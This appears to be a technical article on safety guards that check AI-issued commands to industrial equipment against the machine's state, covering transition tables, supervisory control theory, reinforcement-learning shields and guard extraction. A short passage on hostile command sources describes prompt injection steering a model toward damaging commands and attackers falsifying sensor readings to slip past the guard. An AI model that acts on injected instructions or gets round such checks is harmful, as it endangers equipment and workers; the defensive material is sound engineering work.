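# Machine-state models as guards on AI commands to physical equipment

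## How a machine's state decides which commands it may accept

A machine-state guard sits between a source of commands and a piece of equipment, and checks each command against the equipment's current state before the command takes effect. The same command to switch on a heater is sensible when the tank is full and damaging when it is empty. The guard therefore needs a model that lists the machine's possible states and the commands allowed in each. Industrial controllers have long contained rules of this kind. They matter for AI because researchers now connect large language models to the software that runs physical equipment, and a language model can issue a correctly formed command that is wrong for the machine's current state.

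### Sensors, controllers and the place of the AI system

A cyber-physical system is equipment in which software reads sensors and drives actuators, so a software error can have a physical effect. Lee and Seshia's *Introduction to Embedded Systems* describes such systems as integrating computing, networking and physical processes.

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a US government reference on industrial computing, describes the control loop as the basic unit of a control system. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the temperature of a liquid. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and calculates a correction. It sends the correction to actuators, such as valves, switches and motors. Loops can be nested so that one supplies the set point of another. Their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

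In many factories the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that continuously repeats a cycle called a scan. In each scan, according to *PLCBench* (2026), the PLC reads sensor values and application data, evaluates its program using stored state and operator settings, and sends new commands to the actuators. A command from outside usually reaches the PLC as a changed value in its memory and has no physical effect until a scan acts on it.

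An AI system rarely replaces the PLC. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, found that the applied literature on driving and cyber-physical systems consistently puts the language model above a low-level controller. The controller works at millisecond rates, and the model revises its parameters every few seconds or minutes. Speed is one reason for this arrangement. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) puts the inference time of a language-model planner in its example at about a second, which is far too slow for regulating a fast process. The paper describes the same layering in factories, where certified PLC programs hold the interlocks that must act in real time, and scheduling software, operator screens and learned policies work on top. An interlock is a rule, in hardware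 or controller software, that blocks an action unless a stated condition holds.

From this upper position, an AI system can send two kinds of command. A discrete command, such as "open the drain", is a request to change mode or start a sequence. A set-point command gives an existing control loop a value to hold. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) uses discrete commands, packaging machine functions as "skills" that an agent can call. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), the language model sets composition targets for a distillation column and leaves the underlying regulating loops unchanged. According to *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), real plants mostly need both kinds, because a fault first forces a change of mode and the new mode then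 needs new set points.

It is less clear how common this is outside research. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries, sorts AI uses by the Purdue Model, a layered map of industrial networks with field devices at level 0 and business systems at levels 4 and 5. According to the agencies, language models are typically used at the business levels, perhaps on data exported from the plant, and predictive machine learning is used nearer the machinery. A language model that writes to a controller goes beyond that typical use, but working examples exist.

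### A language model with write access to a coating machine

*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to let operators talk to a machine instead of using touch-screen menus. A language model has three tools: one reads a value, one writes a value, and one adjusts a value by an amount or a percentage. Each tool reaches the PLC through OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial automation. The model chooses the tool and fills in its arguments, and ordinary program code does the arithmetic and writes the values.

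The first test used a Siemens PLC holding four values (a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields) and gave five models the same 50 commands. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano each carried out 48 correctly, GPT-5 mini 49, and two open-weight models 45 each. The most common error was leaving out a minus sign. When told to reduce the speed by 10, GPT-5 passed 10 instead of −10 to the adjusting tool, which raised the speed. Qwen3:32b once ran its tools twice and raised the speed by 40 instead of 20. GPT-5 nano interpreted "drop" as "set" and set the motor speed to 5 instead of reducing it by 5.

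These scores measure how accurately a model translates words into values. A command counted as correct when the resulting values matched what the operator had asked for, regardless of the machine's condition. One test command was to halve the speed and lower the temperature by 100. A model that did so and filled in the text fields earned full credit, whatever the effect on a real process would have been.

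The group then moved the system to a deployed machine in which a robot arm spray-coats bundles of wire with a polymer. Here the model could change settings such as application speed and spraying pressure, and start whole sequences. When an operator asks it to start the process at 20% higher speed, it makes two tool calls. One raises the application speed, and the other writes the name of the coating sequence into a variable that the PLC monitors. The PLC recognises the name and sends a job number to the robot's controller, and the robot starts coating.

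*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) points out that this architecture has no safety check between the model and the controller. Hofmann and colleagues note that safety levels or human approvals could be added there. The PLC program may refuse some commands, as PLC programs often do, but Hofmann and colleagues do not describe its interlocks. The model can read a minimum and a maximum for each setting, which gives some protection against absurd values, but a speed within those limits can still be wrong while a worker is changing the wire bundle.

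In *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents propose recovery actions for faulty process equipment, including a simulated mixing module. Deterministic code tests each proposal against interlocks, operating limits and process dynamics before any actuator moves. If the agents find no acceptable plan within a set time, a safety fallback takes over.

*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent that changes set-points on a commercial air-handling plant of the kind that supplies industrial dry rooms. Every change the agent makes goes through a single write path. Code on that path checks whether the variable is on an allowed list, whether the value is in range, whether a person has written to the plant recently, and whether the change respects limits on step size, cumulative change and waiting time. It then writes the value, reads it back and records the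 command. Most of these checks concern the value itself and earlier changes. A machine-state guard also checks the physical condition of the equipment at the moment of the command.

### States, transitions and the guard

The usual model for a machine's condition is a finite-state machine. Brown University's CS1600 course uses Lee and Seshia's formal definition, which has five parts: (States, Inputs, Outputs, update, initialState). The update function takes the present state and an input, and returns the next state and an output. *Formal System Modeling* (Tripakis, 2019) uses separate symbols for these results, with δ for the transition function, which gives the next state, and λ for the outputs. The guard depends mainly on δ.

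For a machine under command it helps to divide the inputs. Commands, the set C, are requests that the guard can refuse. Events, the set E, happen whatever the guard does: the level rises, a part fails, a person opens a door. With S for the set of states and s₀ for the initial state, the transition function is

δ : S × (C ∪ E) → S

In practice, engineers fill in only some of the entries in δ. If δ has no entry for a command in the present state, the transition is invalid and the guard refuses the command. The guard cannot refuse an event such as a rising level, so a model that leaves out an event that can happen is incomplete. Once that event occurs, the guard works from the wrong state.

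The guard also has no direct access to the machine state, meaning the actual condition of the equipment. It works from the sensed state, an estimate assembled from sensor readings, messages and its own record of past commands. Writing ŝ for the sensed state and c for the command, the guard is a function

G(ŝ, c) → allow, refuse, or replace with c′

where c′ is some other command. If an AI system asks for the tank to be filled to 98%, for instance, a guard might substitute a lower target.

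Taukoor and colleagues distinguish translation from admission. Translation, T(c) → a, identifies the action a that a request c names. Admission, A(c, s, a) → {allow, deny}, decides whether that action is acceptable in machine state s. The 50 commands on the coating machine's Siemens PLC tested translation. A guard performs admission, but it can also answer with a replacement, and it uses ŝ in place of s because only ŝ is available. Better translation does not remove the need for a guard, because even a correct PLC write for "heater on" can switch on the heater in an empty tank.

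### The mixing tank

The running example is a mixing tank with an inlet valve, a drain valve, a heater and a level sensor. All its numbers are illustrative. The tank has two safety rules. The heater may run only when the level is at least 20% and the drain is closed, because otherwise the heating element could be exposed to air. The inlet must be shut by the time the level reaches 95%, to prevent an overflow. Taukoor and colleagues wrote comparable rules for a tank in their tests, which allow the inlet to open at 50% full but not at 96%.

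The tank has six states. In Empty and Ready, both valves are shut and the heater is off; the two states differ only in whether the tank holds more than 2% liquid. The inlet is open in Filling, the drain is open in Draining, and in Heating the heater is on and both valves are shut. The tank is in Fault when something has gone wrong. The controller then shuts both valves and switches off the heater, and the guard refuses every command except a defined reset. The initial state is Empty, which assumes that someone has confirmed the tank is empty when the guard starts.

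| Present state | Command or event | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Command: open inlet | None | Filling |
| Filling | Command: close inlet | None | Ready (Empty if level is 2% or lower) |
| Filling | Event: level reaches 95% with inlet open | None | Fault |
| Ready | Command: open inlet | Level below 95% | Filling |
| Ready | Command: heater on | Level at least 20%, drain closed | Heating |
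| Ready | Command: open drain | None | Draining |
| Heating | Command: heater off | None | Ready |
| Heating | Event: level falls below 20%, or drain opens | None | Fault |
| Draining | Command: close drain | None | Ready (Empty if level is 2% or lower) |
| Any except Fault | Event: a part fails, or a reading contradicts the state | None | Fault |
| Fault | Command: reset | Reset checks passed | Ready (Empty if level is 2% or lower) |

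The model is finite even though the level is continuous, because the table uses the level only in yes-or-no comparisons (above 2%, at least 20%, below 95%). The guard can treat the results as part of its input, so the number of possible inputs stays finite.

Seven commands and six states make 42 combinations, and the table has entries for eight of them. The guard refuses the other 34 whatever the level. Some of these refusals look unnecessary, such as the one for "Close inlet" in Ready, when the inlet valve is already shut. The refusal does no harm if the sensed state is right. But if the inlet is actually open, the guard has refused the one command that would have helped, so a real design might allow such commands.

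Now suppose the tank is Ready, the level is 60%, the drain is closed, and the AI system sends "heater on". The guard finds the entry for that command under the Ready state, checks that 60% is at least 20% and that the drain reads closed, and returns "allow". The PLC picks up the request in its next scan and switches on the heater, and the sensed state becomes Heating.

Suppose the same command arrives at the same level, 60%, but while an operator is emptying a fuller tank. The state is Draining, and the table has no entry for "heater on" in that state, so the guard rejects the command and the heater stays off. A check on the level alone would have accepted it. In Ready at 12%, the guard would find the entry, but the level condition would fail and the heater would again stay off. The command is the same in each case, so its wording can't determine whether the guard should accept it. Similarly,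 a command to set a machine's speed may be acceptable while a protective light curtain is clear but unacceptable once someone breaks the beam.

### Three questions about one command

In the walk-through above, the only check was whether the transition is in the table. This takes a lookup and a few comparisons, which a PLC can do within a scan. D'Agati and colleagues note that PLC programs routinely interlock commands this way, using state that the PLC itself owns.

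The guard has to check whether a transition is safe given what may follow. Suppose the open inlet raises the level by half a percentage point per second, and the valve takes four seconds to shut, with liquid running at the full rate until it has. The level then rises two points after any command to close, so that command must come by 93% to stop the level at 95%. Now the AI system sends "open inlet" while the tank is in the Ready state at 94%. The table has an entry for this command, and the condition "below 95%" holds, so a guard that only checks the table will allow it. Two seconds later the level reaches 95% with the inlet open, and no command sent in the meantime could have prevented it. The rising level is an uncontrollable event. To refuse the command at 94%, the guard has to work out beforehand which states such events can lead to.

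A guard can accept a dangerous command if the state it senses is wrong. If the level sensor sticks at 60% while a slow leak lowers the real level to 10%, the AI system may send "heater on" while the guard records the state as Ready. The guard accepts the command because the table has an entry for it, the sensed level passes, and the model predicts no dangerous result. The heater then comes on in a nearly empty tank. More careful reasoning about the table cannot catch this error, because the error is in the sensor reading. Catching it takes evidence about the sensor, such as a second instrument or a flow record that is inconsistent with the reported level. A reading can also be correct when the guard takes it but out of date by the time the heater switches on, which requires separate remedies.

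### Mistaken and hostile command sources

NIST lists hostile governments, malicious intruders, disgruntled employees and human error among the threats to industrial systems. Attacks and mistakes can both reach equipment through an AI system.

GPT-5's lost minus sign is an accidental error. A correct table will stop only those accidental errors that result in commands for invalid transitions. If the machine may safely run 10 units faster in its present state, the guard will allow the increase even though the operator asked for a decrease, because it compares commands with the machine's state and has no record of what the operator wanted. Reading the value back to the operator is a better defence against that error.

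A hostile source can deliberately try one command after another until something passes, or wait for the moment when an allowed command does the most damage. An attacker could gain this influence through prompt injection, which CISA names as a risk specific to AI-enabled systems. The attacker plants instructions in text that the model will process, and the model may then act on them. An attacker who can read the level can easily choose to open the inlet at 94%, whereas a mistaken source would rarely do so by accident.

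The attacker may also leave the commands unchanged and falsify the readings. NIST's list of possible incidents includes inaccurate information sent to operators to disguise unauthorised changes or provoke the wrong action. A second sensor for level protects against the first one sticking, but much less against an intruder who can overwrite both values. NIST likewise warns that redundancy in supervisory control systems may not be enough against a malicious attack. Defending against these attacks means controlling who can send commands, who can edit the transition table, and which devices can supply the sensed state.

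Engineers therefore use separate standards for the two problems, IEC 61508 for functional safety and IEC 62443 for industrial cybersecurity. Taukoor and colleagues cite both but do not claim compliance with either. Their threat model includes an attacker who submits commands, but it excludes network attacks and assumes that the controller and the hardware interlocks behave as specified. Under those assumptions, a state check helps protect against a hostile source of commands as well as a mistaken one. The assumptions do not cover an intruder who can rewrite the table or the level reading, in which case the guard will approve whatever the altered data permit.

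## Working out the permitted commands for each state

The mixing tank's transition table allows "open inlet" at 94%, although the rising level then puts the tank into Fault. Any guard that checks one transition at a time can fail this way.

Software monitors can also act too late. The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) says that much of the work on enforcing rules at run time changes a system's behaviour only once the observed events would start to break a rule. For a learning system, that may be too late. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) explains that when a monitor recognises a coming violation, the equipment may already be in a state with no safe way out. The guard therefore has to identify such states in advance so that it can refuse commands that lead to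 them.

### Supervisory control theory

The classic method for finding those states is supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham introduced in the 1980s. It starts from a finite-state model of the uncontrolled equipment, which control engineers call the plant. The designer sorts the plant's events into controllable events, which a supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable events, which it can't. The supervisor tracks the plant's progress and disables some controllable events in each state. The plant determines which of the remaining events happens, as Tong and Cai (2026) explain in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*.

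In the notation of the mixing tank, the commands in C are controllable and the events in E are uncontrollable. A supervisor is then a guard whose table is calculated. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, point out that many real controllers issue commands, to which the machine reacts, rather than disabling them. The original theory, in which a supervisor only disables commands, suits an AI system better than a conventional controller, because the guard does not choose when the AI system's commands arrive and a simple guard can only stop some of them.

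A supervisor has to meet two requirements. The first, controllability, is about safety. Let K be the set of states in which the supervisor lets the machine be. K is controllable if

δ(s, e) ∈ K for every s in K and every event e in E that can occur in s

so that no uncontrollable event ever leads out of K. (Ramadge and Wonham's theory states this for sequences of events, but states are enough for rules that forbid certain states.) Once K is known, the permitted set for a state s follows directly:

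P(s) = { c ∈ C : δ(s, c) ∈ K }

The other requirement, nonblocking behaviour, is that the supervised machine must always be able to finish its work. The designer chooses goal states (called marked states in the literature), such as a full tank with the inlet shut, and some sequence of transitions must lead to a goal state from every state the supervised machine can reach. *Communicating Processes with Data for Supervisory Coordination* (2012) explains this as the absence of deadlock, where nothing more can happen, and of livelock, where events continue but the work never finishes. Without this requirement, a guard that refuses every command would often pass as safe.

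The calculation removes bad states until none are left:

1. Label every forbidden state as bad.
2. Label as bad every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a bad state. Repeat until this adds nothing.
3. Among the other states, label as bad every state from which no sequence of transitions through the remaining states leads to a goal state.
4. Delete the bad states and return to step 2. Stop when a whole round deletes nothing.

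If the initial state remains, the remaining states form K. Otherwise, no supervisor can meet both requirements. The procedure must end because the model is finite and every round before the last deletes something. Reniers and Cai give the worst-case running time as proportional to |Q|²|Σ|, where |Q| is the number of states and |Σ| is the number of different events, including commands.

The result is also the most permissive supervisor possible for that model. If two supervised versions of a machine are both controllable and nonblocking, so is the version that allows everything either of them allows. *Compositional and Abstraction-Based Approach for Synthesis of Edit Functions for Opacity Enforcement* (2019) uses this fact to show that a single least restrictive version exists. The algorithm finds this version because it deletes a state only when keeping it would break a requirement. An engineer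 who writes a table by hand may forbid useful commands out of caution and still overlook a dangerous one.

### A filling tank in three versions

A reduced version of the mixing tank, without the drain and the heater, shows how much the permitted commands depend on what the guard can do. As before, the figures are illustrative. The level can be Low, Mid, High or Over, and Over is forbidden. The inlet is open or closed, and the commands are "open inlet" and "close inlet". While the inlet is open, the level can rise one step at any moment, and the rise is uncontrollable. The tank starts at Low with the inlet closed, and the goal state is High with the inlet closed.

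Suppose the guard can only refuse commands. Over is bad. High with the inlet open is also bad, because the rise leads from there to Over. Mid with the inlet open is bad because the rise leads to High with the inlet open, and Low with the inlet open is bad because the rise leads to Mid with the inlet open. Every state with an open inlet is therefore bad, so the guard must refuse "open inlet" at every level.

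Permitting "close inlet" does not solve the problem, because the guard cannot make the AI system send that command, and the calculation has to cover the case in which the AI system sends nothing. With the inlet permanently shut, a tank that starts at Low can never reach High, so step 3 deletes the initial state as well and the algorithm returns no supervisor.

If the guard can close the inlet itself, the closure is what Reniers and Cai call a forcible event. The supervisor can make it happen, and it pre-empts any other event, including an uncontrollable one. Tong and Cai give the example of an emergency shutdown. In step 2, a state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a bad state is now bad only if no forcible event leads from it to a state that is still good.

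Over is still bad. But High with the inlet open survives, provided the guard closes the inlet before the next rise, because the forced closure leads to High with the inlet closed. Mid and Low with the inlet open survive without forcing, because a rise from either leads to a surviving state. The guard can therefore allow "open inlet" at Low and Mid, and close the inlet when the level reaches High. The calculation also permits "open inlet" at High, since the guard would close the valve again before the level moved. That would achieve nothing and wear out the valve, so an engineer would add a rule against it.

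Finally, suppose that closure takes effect one step late, so that the level rises once more after the guard sends the command. The model then needs a third valve condition, "closing", during which the level rises one step and the inlet shuts. At High with the inlet open, the guard can no longer guarantee that the level stays below Over. If it waits, the level may rise to Over, and if it closes the inlet, the level rises to Over while the valve is shutting. The guard therefore has to send "close inlet" earlier, as soon as the tank is at Mid with the inlet open, which brings the tank to High with the inlet shut.

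| Situation | Guard can only refuse | Guard can close before the next rise | Closure takes effect one step late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet open at Low | Lost | Safe | Safe |
| Inlet open at Mid | Lost | Safe | Guard must close now |
| Inlet open at High | Lost | Guard must close now | Lost |
| Command "open inlet" at Low | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Command "open inlet" at Mid | Refuse | Allow | Allow, then close at once |
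| Command "open inlet" at High | Refuse | Safe but useless | Refuse |

The late closure only roughly represents a valve that takes four seconds to shut, and modelling rates and delays in seconds would require a finer model. The example still shows how a correct calculation can produce a dangerous guard. *Communicating Processes with Data for Supervisory Coordination* notes that supervisory control assumes the supervisor reacts fast enough to what the machine does. If an engineer calculates the permitted commands for a valve that closes promptly but then installs a slow one, the guard waits until High and the tank overflows.

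Reniers and Cai use a small production line to show the benefit of forcing events. One machine passes parts to a second, and one part can wait between them. The supervisor cannot control when the first machine finishes a part. If the supervisor can only disable events, it must not start the first machine while a part is waiting, because that machine might finish and have nowhere to put its part. If it can also force the second machine to start, it can let the first machine run while a part is waiting and the second is idle, because it can always clear the waiting part in time.

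An event can also be both forcible and uncontrollable. Reniers and Cai give the example of landing a plane, which a supervisor can order sooner but nobody can prevent forever. Closing the inlet should be treated similarly. If the designer classes "close inlet" as uncontrollable, the calculation has to produce a guard that never refuses it. This would fix a problem in the six-state table, where the guard rejects "close inlet" in Ready even when the valve is actually open.

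### Shields: the same calculation as a game

Machine learning researchers use a closely related calculation called shielding. In 2015, Bloem and colleagues proposed enforcing safety rules on a running system by attaching a computed component called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Such an agent normally finds out that an action is bad by trying it, which is much less tolerable with a boiler than in a video game.

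The shield comes from a game between two players, the environment and the system. In each turn the environment picks what happens next, such as how far the level has moved, and then the system picks an action. The system wins if the play never visits a forbidden state, however long it lasts. The winning region W contains the states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. If g is the present state of the game and l the latest observation, the shield permits the actions

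{ a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

W takes the place of K, and a computer finds W by the same kind of backward search as in step 2. Because the system acts on every turn, the game resembles the versions of the tank in which the guard can close the inlet itself. The game has no counterpart to the nonblocking requirement, though. A shield must always leave the agent at least one action, but the game does not require that the tank ever be filled.

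Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The tank must not overflow or run dry. The agent's task is to save energy without knowing how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

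The shield for this tank prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. In the worst case, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second with no outflow add 6 litres, so a tank at 93 reaches 99 at most, but a tank at 94 could reach the forbidden 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve shut can drain 3 litres. Both limits come from the calculation and were not written into the rules. For this one tank and one valve, the calculation uses a game with 602 states.

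A shield can act before or after the agent's choice. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, replaces the agent's choice only if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranking of actions, and the post-shield takes the first safe one. They prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation.

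A reinforcement-learning algorithm can be built to select only from the list of permitted commands. But a language model that receives the list as text can still send a different command, so the guard has to check the command afterwards anyway. Post-shielding also works with an agent that has finished learning and has no information about the shield, which is the usual situation when a factory gets a language model from a supplier.

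In the Atari experiments that Könighofer and colleagues describe, Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for 31 video games and computed shields that looked a limited number of steps ahead. The survey calls the result the safest learning agents for those games at the time. More recently, Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compared shielded and unshielded agents on small grid worlds, with five training runs for each setting. Their shields work with probabilities. The risk of action a in state s is

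risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in s′, and p(s′) is the lowest chance of later reaching an unsafe state that any strategy could achieve from there. The shield permits an action if its risk does not exceed a threshold. If every action exceeds it, the shield permits the least risky.

In one grid, the agent had to cross slippery ground past pools of lava to reach a goal, and it slipped sideways with probability 0.1. Pranger and Könighofer trained shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. These agents earned high rewards early and had only a few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another grid, an adversary tried to catch the agent, and the shield allowed no risk. The shielded agent soon learned to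 reach the goal, while the unshielded one kept earning low rewards and was caught more and more often.

These results are encouraging about learning but are weak evidence about factories, because Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the shield's model automatically from the grid world, which guarantees that the two match. A model of a real tank has no such guarantee. A threshold above zero also needs some care, because the risk formula assumes that the safest possible choices follow the action. An agent that uses up its allowance at every step can therefore run a much higher risk over a whole shift than the threshold suggests.

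### Getting readable conditions out of the calculation

A computed supervisor is at first a large set of safe states. A maintenance engineer cannot review 100,000 rows, and a PLC programmer would much rather have a condition to attach to each command. Guard extraction derives these conditions from the set. In this technique, "guard" means the condition on a single transition, such as "level at least 20%". The component that checks commands evaluates these guards.

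*Guard extraction for modeling and control of a collaborative assembly station* (Dahl, Bengtsson and colleagues, 2020) applies guard extraction to a station at Chalmers University of Technology where a person and a robot mount parts on a diesel engine. The method searches backwards from the forbidden states to find every state from which uncontrollable transitions can lead to a forbidden one. It removes all of these, including the forbidden states themselves, from the states the machine can reach, which leaves the safe states. For each command, it then runs the transition backwards from the safe states to find exactly the states from which the command is safe. A formula describing those states becomes the command's new condition.

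Dahl and colleagues illustrate this with two on-off variables that must not both be on. In the mixing tank these could be h for "heater on" and d for "drain open", with the rule ¬(h ∧ d). Both start off. The command "heater on" has the original condition ¬h, changes h to true and leaves d alone. After the command, the tank is in a safe state with h true only if d is false. Since the command does not change d, d must have been false beforehand too. The extracted condition is therefore

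¬h ∧ ¬d

The condition already included ¬h, and the calculation has added ¬d, which means the drain must be closed. The same steps give "open drain" the condition that the heater is off. From one rule about a forbidden combination, the engineer gets a condition for each of the two commands that could produce it. For the tank with the late-closing valve, extraction would give "open inlet" the condition that the level is Low or Mid.

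At the assembly station, the robot picks up a gripping tool from a stand with a tool changer that locks and unlocks. Dahl and colleagues wrote five rules, one of which requires the gripper to stay closed while the tool hangs on its stand. The calculation produced new conditions for six commands and left 1056 safe states. Some of the conditions are easy to read. For example, the gripper may open only when the changer is locked and the tool is on the robot. The condition for closing the gripper is harder to read, with four alternatives that combine the robot's measured position with its commanded or last known position.

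Dahl and colleagues concede that the computed conditions are arguably more complex than the five rules behind them. The software often includes redundant terms, so people have to simplify the conditions to understand them. For a safety review, it is probably better to inspect the rules and the model, and to treat the extracted conditions as program output generated from them.

The method keeps the station out of forbidden states but does not guarantee that a job can always finish, so Dahl and colleagues say that engineers must separately check that a path to the goal exists whenever an operation can begin. The conditions hold only if the machine starts in a state from which it can still avoid the forbidden ones. The designer also has to choose what counts as uncontrollable. Dahl and colleagues class the release of a shared resource as uncontrollable, even though the controller could delay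 it, because they never want it to wait.

### What the model leaves out

All these proofs are about the model. If the filling tank also has a bypass pipe with a hand-operated valve, the level can rise while the inlet is closed. When that event is added to the version in which the guard can close the inlet promptly, High with the inlet closed becomes bad, because the level can rise to Over and the inlet is already closed. Mid and Low with the inlet closed then become bad too, as does every state with the inlet open, so the algorithm finds no supervisor. The engineer can see from this result that the tank needs a lock on the bypass or a drain that the guard can open.

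If the engineer forgets to model the bypass, the same algorithm still returns a supervisor and a proof that the tank can't overflow. That proof is correct for a tank without a bypass, but nothing in the calculation shows that the real tank has one.

A shield built exactly as Alshiekh and colleagues describe permits every action once the environment does something that the model excludes. They require the shield to work only in environments that fit the model, so the game counts any departure as a win for the system and moves to what they call a paradise state, from which the system always wins. This makes mathematical sense, since the shield's guarantee doesn't cover that case, but the shield stops restricting commands just when the model has turned out to be wrong. The mixing tank's table instead sends the tank to Fault when a reading contradicts the state, and a guard that uses a computed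 shield should keep that rule.

The guarantee also assumes that the guard can tell the states apart. When it can't, as under partial observation, there may be no single most permissive supervisor. Tong and Cai prove this for supervisors that work by forcing events.

### When the states multiply

Adding every component to the model to capture missing events multiplies the number of states. The reduced tank has four levels and two inlet positions, which makes 8 states. Adding a drain and a heater, each with two settings, makes 32, and adding four temperature bands makes 128. Two such tanks together have 128 × 128 = 16,384 states, and three have about 2.1 million. Since the worst-case running time grows with the square of the number of states, going from one tank to two raises that bound more than 16,000-fold. Storing the answer also becomes a problem. Könighofer and colleagues report that large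 environments lead to long computations and huge tables of safe actions.

The simplest remedy is to leave out of the model any details that are irrelevant to the safety rule. A shield against overflow has to model the level and the valves but not the recipe. Pranger and Könighofer recommend such reduced models but warn that making them takes considerable expertise. The bypass pipe example shows the danger of wrongly treating a detail as irrelevant.

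Another common solution is to divide the supervisor. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) describes the monolithic approach, which computes one supervisor from one model of the whole plant. Modular supervisors each cover a few components, and a command goes through only if every relevant supervisor permits it. Three separate tanks then need three calculations with 128 states each. Dahl and colleagues similarly process each rule with only the equipment it mentions, though they keep equipment that shares a variable in one group.

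Supervisors that work well alone can block each other when combined. For example, two tanks might share a pump and a heating circuit. If one tank holds the pump while waiting for the circuit, and the other holds the circuit while waiting for the pump, neither job will finish, even though each could still finish according to its own supervisor's model. The combination therefore has to be checked for blocking, which adds back some of the work that using separate supervisors was meant to save.

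When supervisors rely on forcing events, combining them can lose even safety. Reniers and Cai give a small example in which either of two forcible events would pre-empt a harmful one. One supervisor permits only the first of these events, and the other permits only the second. Each supervisor is safe by itself, but together they permit neither event, so the harmful one occurs. In a tank, this could happen if one supervisor relied on closing the inlet and did not permit opening the drain, while the other did the reverse. Classing "close inlet" as a command that every supervisor must permit would prevent this clash.

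Symbolic methods keep the whole model but avoid listing its states. A formula such as "drain closed" describes half the states of the mixing tank at once, and the computer searches by combining formulas. Dahl and colleagues cite work from 1992 that handled more than 10²⁰ states this way. One drawback is the cluttered conditions that their own software produced. Pranger and Könighofer's software still lists states one by one, which restricts it to small models, and they name symbolic computation as future work.

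A system can also skip the complete calculation and look ahead only from the present state. The survey describes a method that analyses the next few steps in the time between two of the agent's decisions. The method sets no limit on how long the analysis may take, so Könighofer and colleagues consider it suitable only where halting the agent to wait for an answer does no harm. For example, the agent can be halted while a tank's inlet is shut, but perhaps not while the tank is filling.

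Abate and colleagues check a single plan instead. An unverified controller, which could be a human operator or an AI planner, proposes its next several inputs. The assurance software simulates them and checks whether they return the machine to a region that a simple backup controller can keep safe indefinitely. If they do, the software applies the first input and stores the rest as a fallback. If they don't, it applies the inputs it stored earlier and then hands over permanently to the backup controller. This avoids computing the permitted set for every state, but the software may have to simulate the whole plan within each time step. Someone must also build the backup controller and prove in advance where it works.

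## When a discrete state is too coarse

In the model of the filling tank with the slow valve, the level rose by "one step" while the inlet was shutting. The model did not specify how many percentage points a step covers or how many seconds it takes. A finite model stays small by grouping many physical conditions into one state, but conditions in the same state can develop differently.

Two mixing tanks can both be in the Filling state at 90% full while one fills at 0.5% of its capacity per second and the other at 2%. If liquid keeps flowing in for 4.5 seconds after the reading, the slow tank stops at about 92% and the fast one at 99%, past the 95% limit. Likewise, a heater in a "warm" state can be holding steady or still getting hotter, and a robot arm in a "near the fence" state can be at rest or moving at full speed.

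Adding states helps only up to a point. Splitting the level into 100 bands and the inflow into ten gives 1,000 combinations, before counting the states of the drain and heater. The alternative is to keep the level as a number and write down how fast it changes.

### When to close the inlet

Suppose a larger pump now fills the mixing tank at 2% per second. The valve takes 3 seconds to shut, the level reading is 1 second old, and a command takes 0.5 seconds to reach the valve. These figures are illustrative, like the tank's others. If liquid enters at the full rate until the valve has completely shut, the guard must send "close inlet" when the reading is

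95 − 2 × (1 + 0.5 + 3) = 86%

When the display shows 86%, the liquid is at 88%. It reaches 89% by the time the valve starts to move, and 95% when the valve is shut.

Assuming full flow is cautious. If the flow fell steadily to zero as the valve closed, those 3 seconds would add 3 points instead of 6, and the guard could wait until 89%. But the guard could rely on that only after an engineer had measured the valve.

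The calculation also assumes that the guard checks the level continuously. A guard that checks once a second could get one reading at 85.9% and the next at almost 88%, so it would have to close the inlet at 84%. A guard that runs only when a command arrives could miss the threshold altogether, so the guard has to run on every scan.

The right threshold depends on the inflow as well as the level. With L for the reading in percent and r for the inflow in percent per second, the inlet can still close in time if

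L + 4.5r ≤ 95

At 2% per second this gives 86%, and at 0.5% per second it gives 92.75%. A guard that applied the 86% threshold to both rates would cut off the slow fill almost seven percentage points early.

### Modes with their own equations

A hybrid automaton combines named modes with quantities that change continuously, and each mode has its own equations of motion. *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* (Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, 1995) describes it as a finite automaton with variables that evolve over time.

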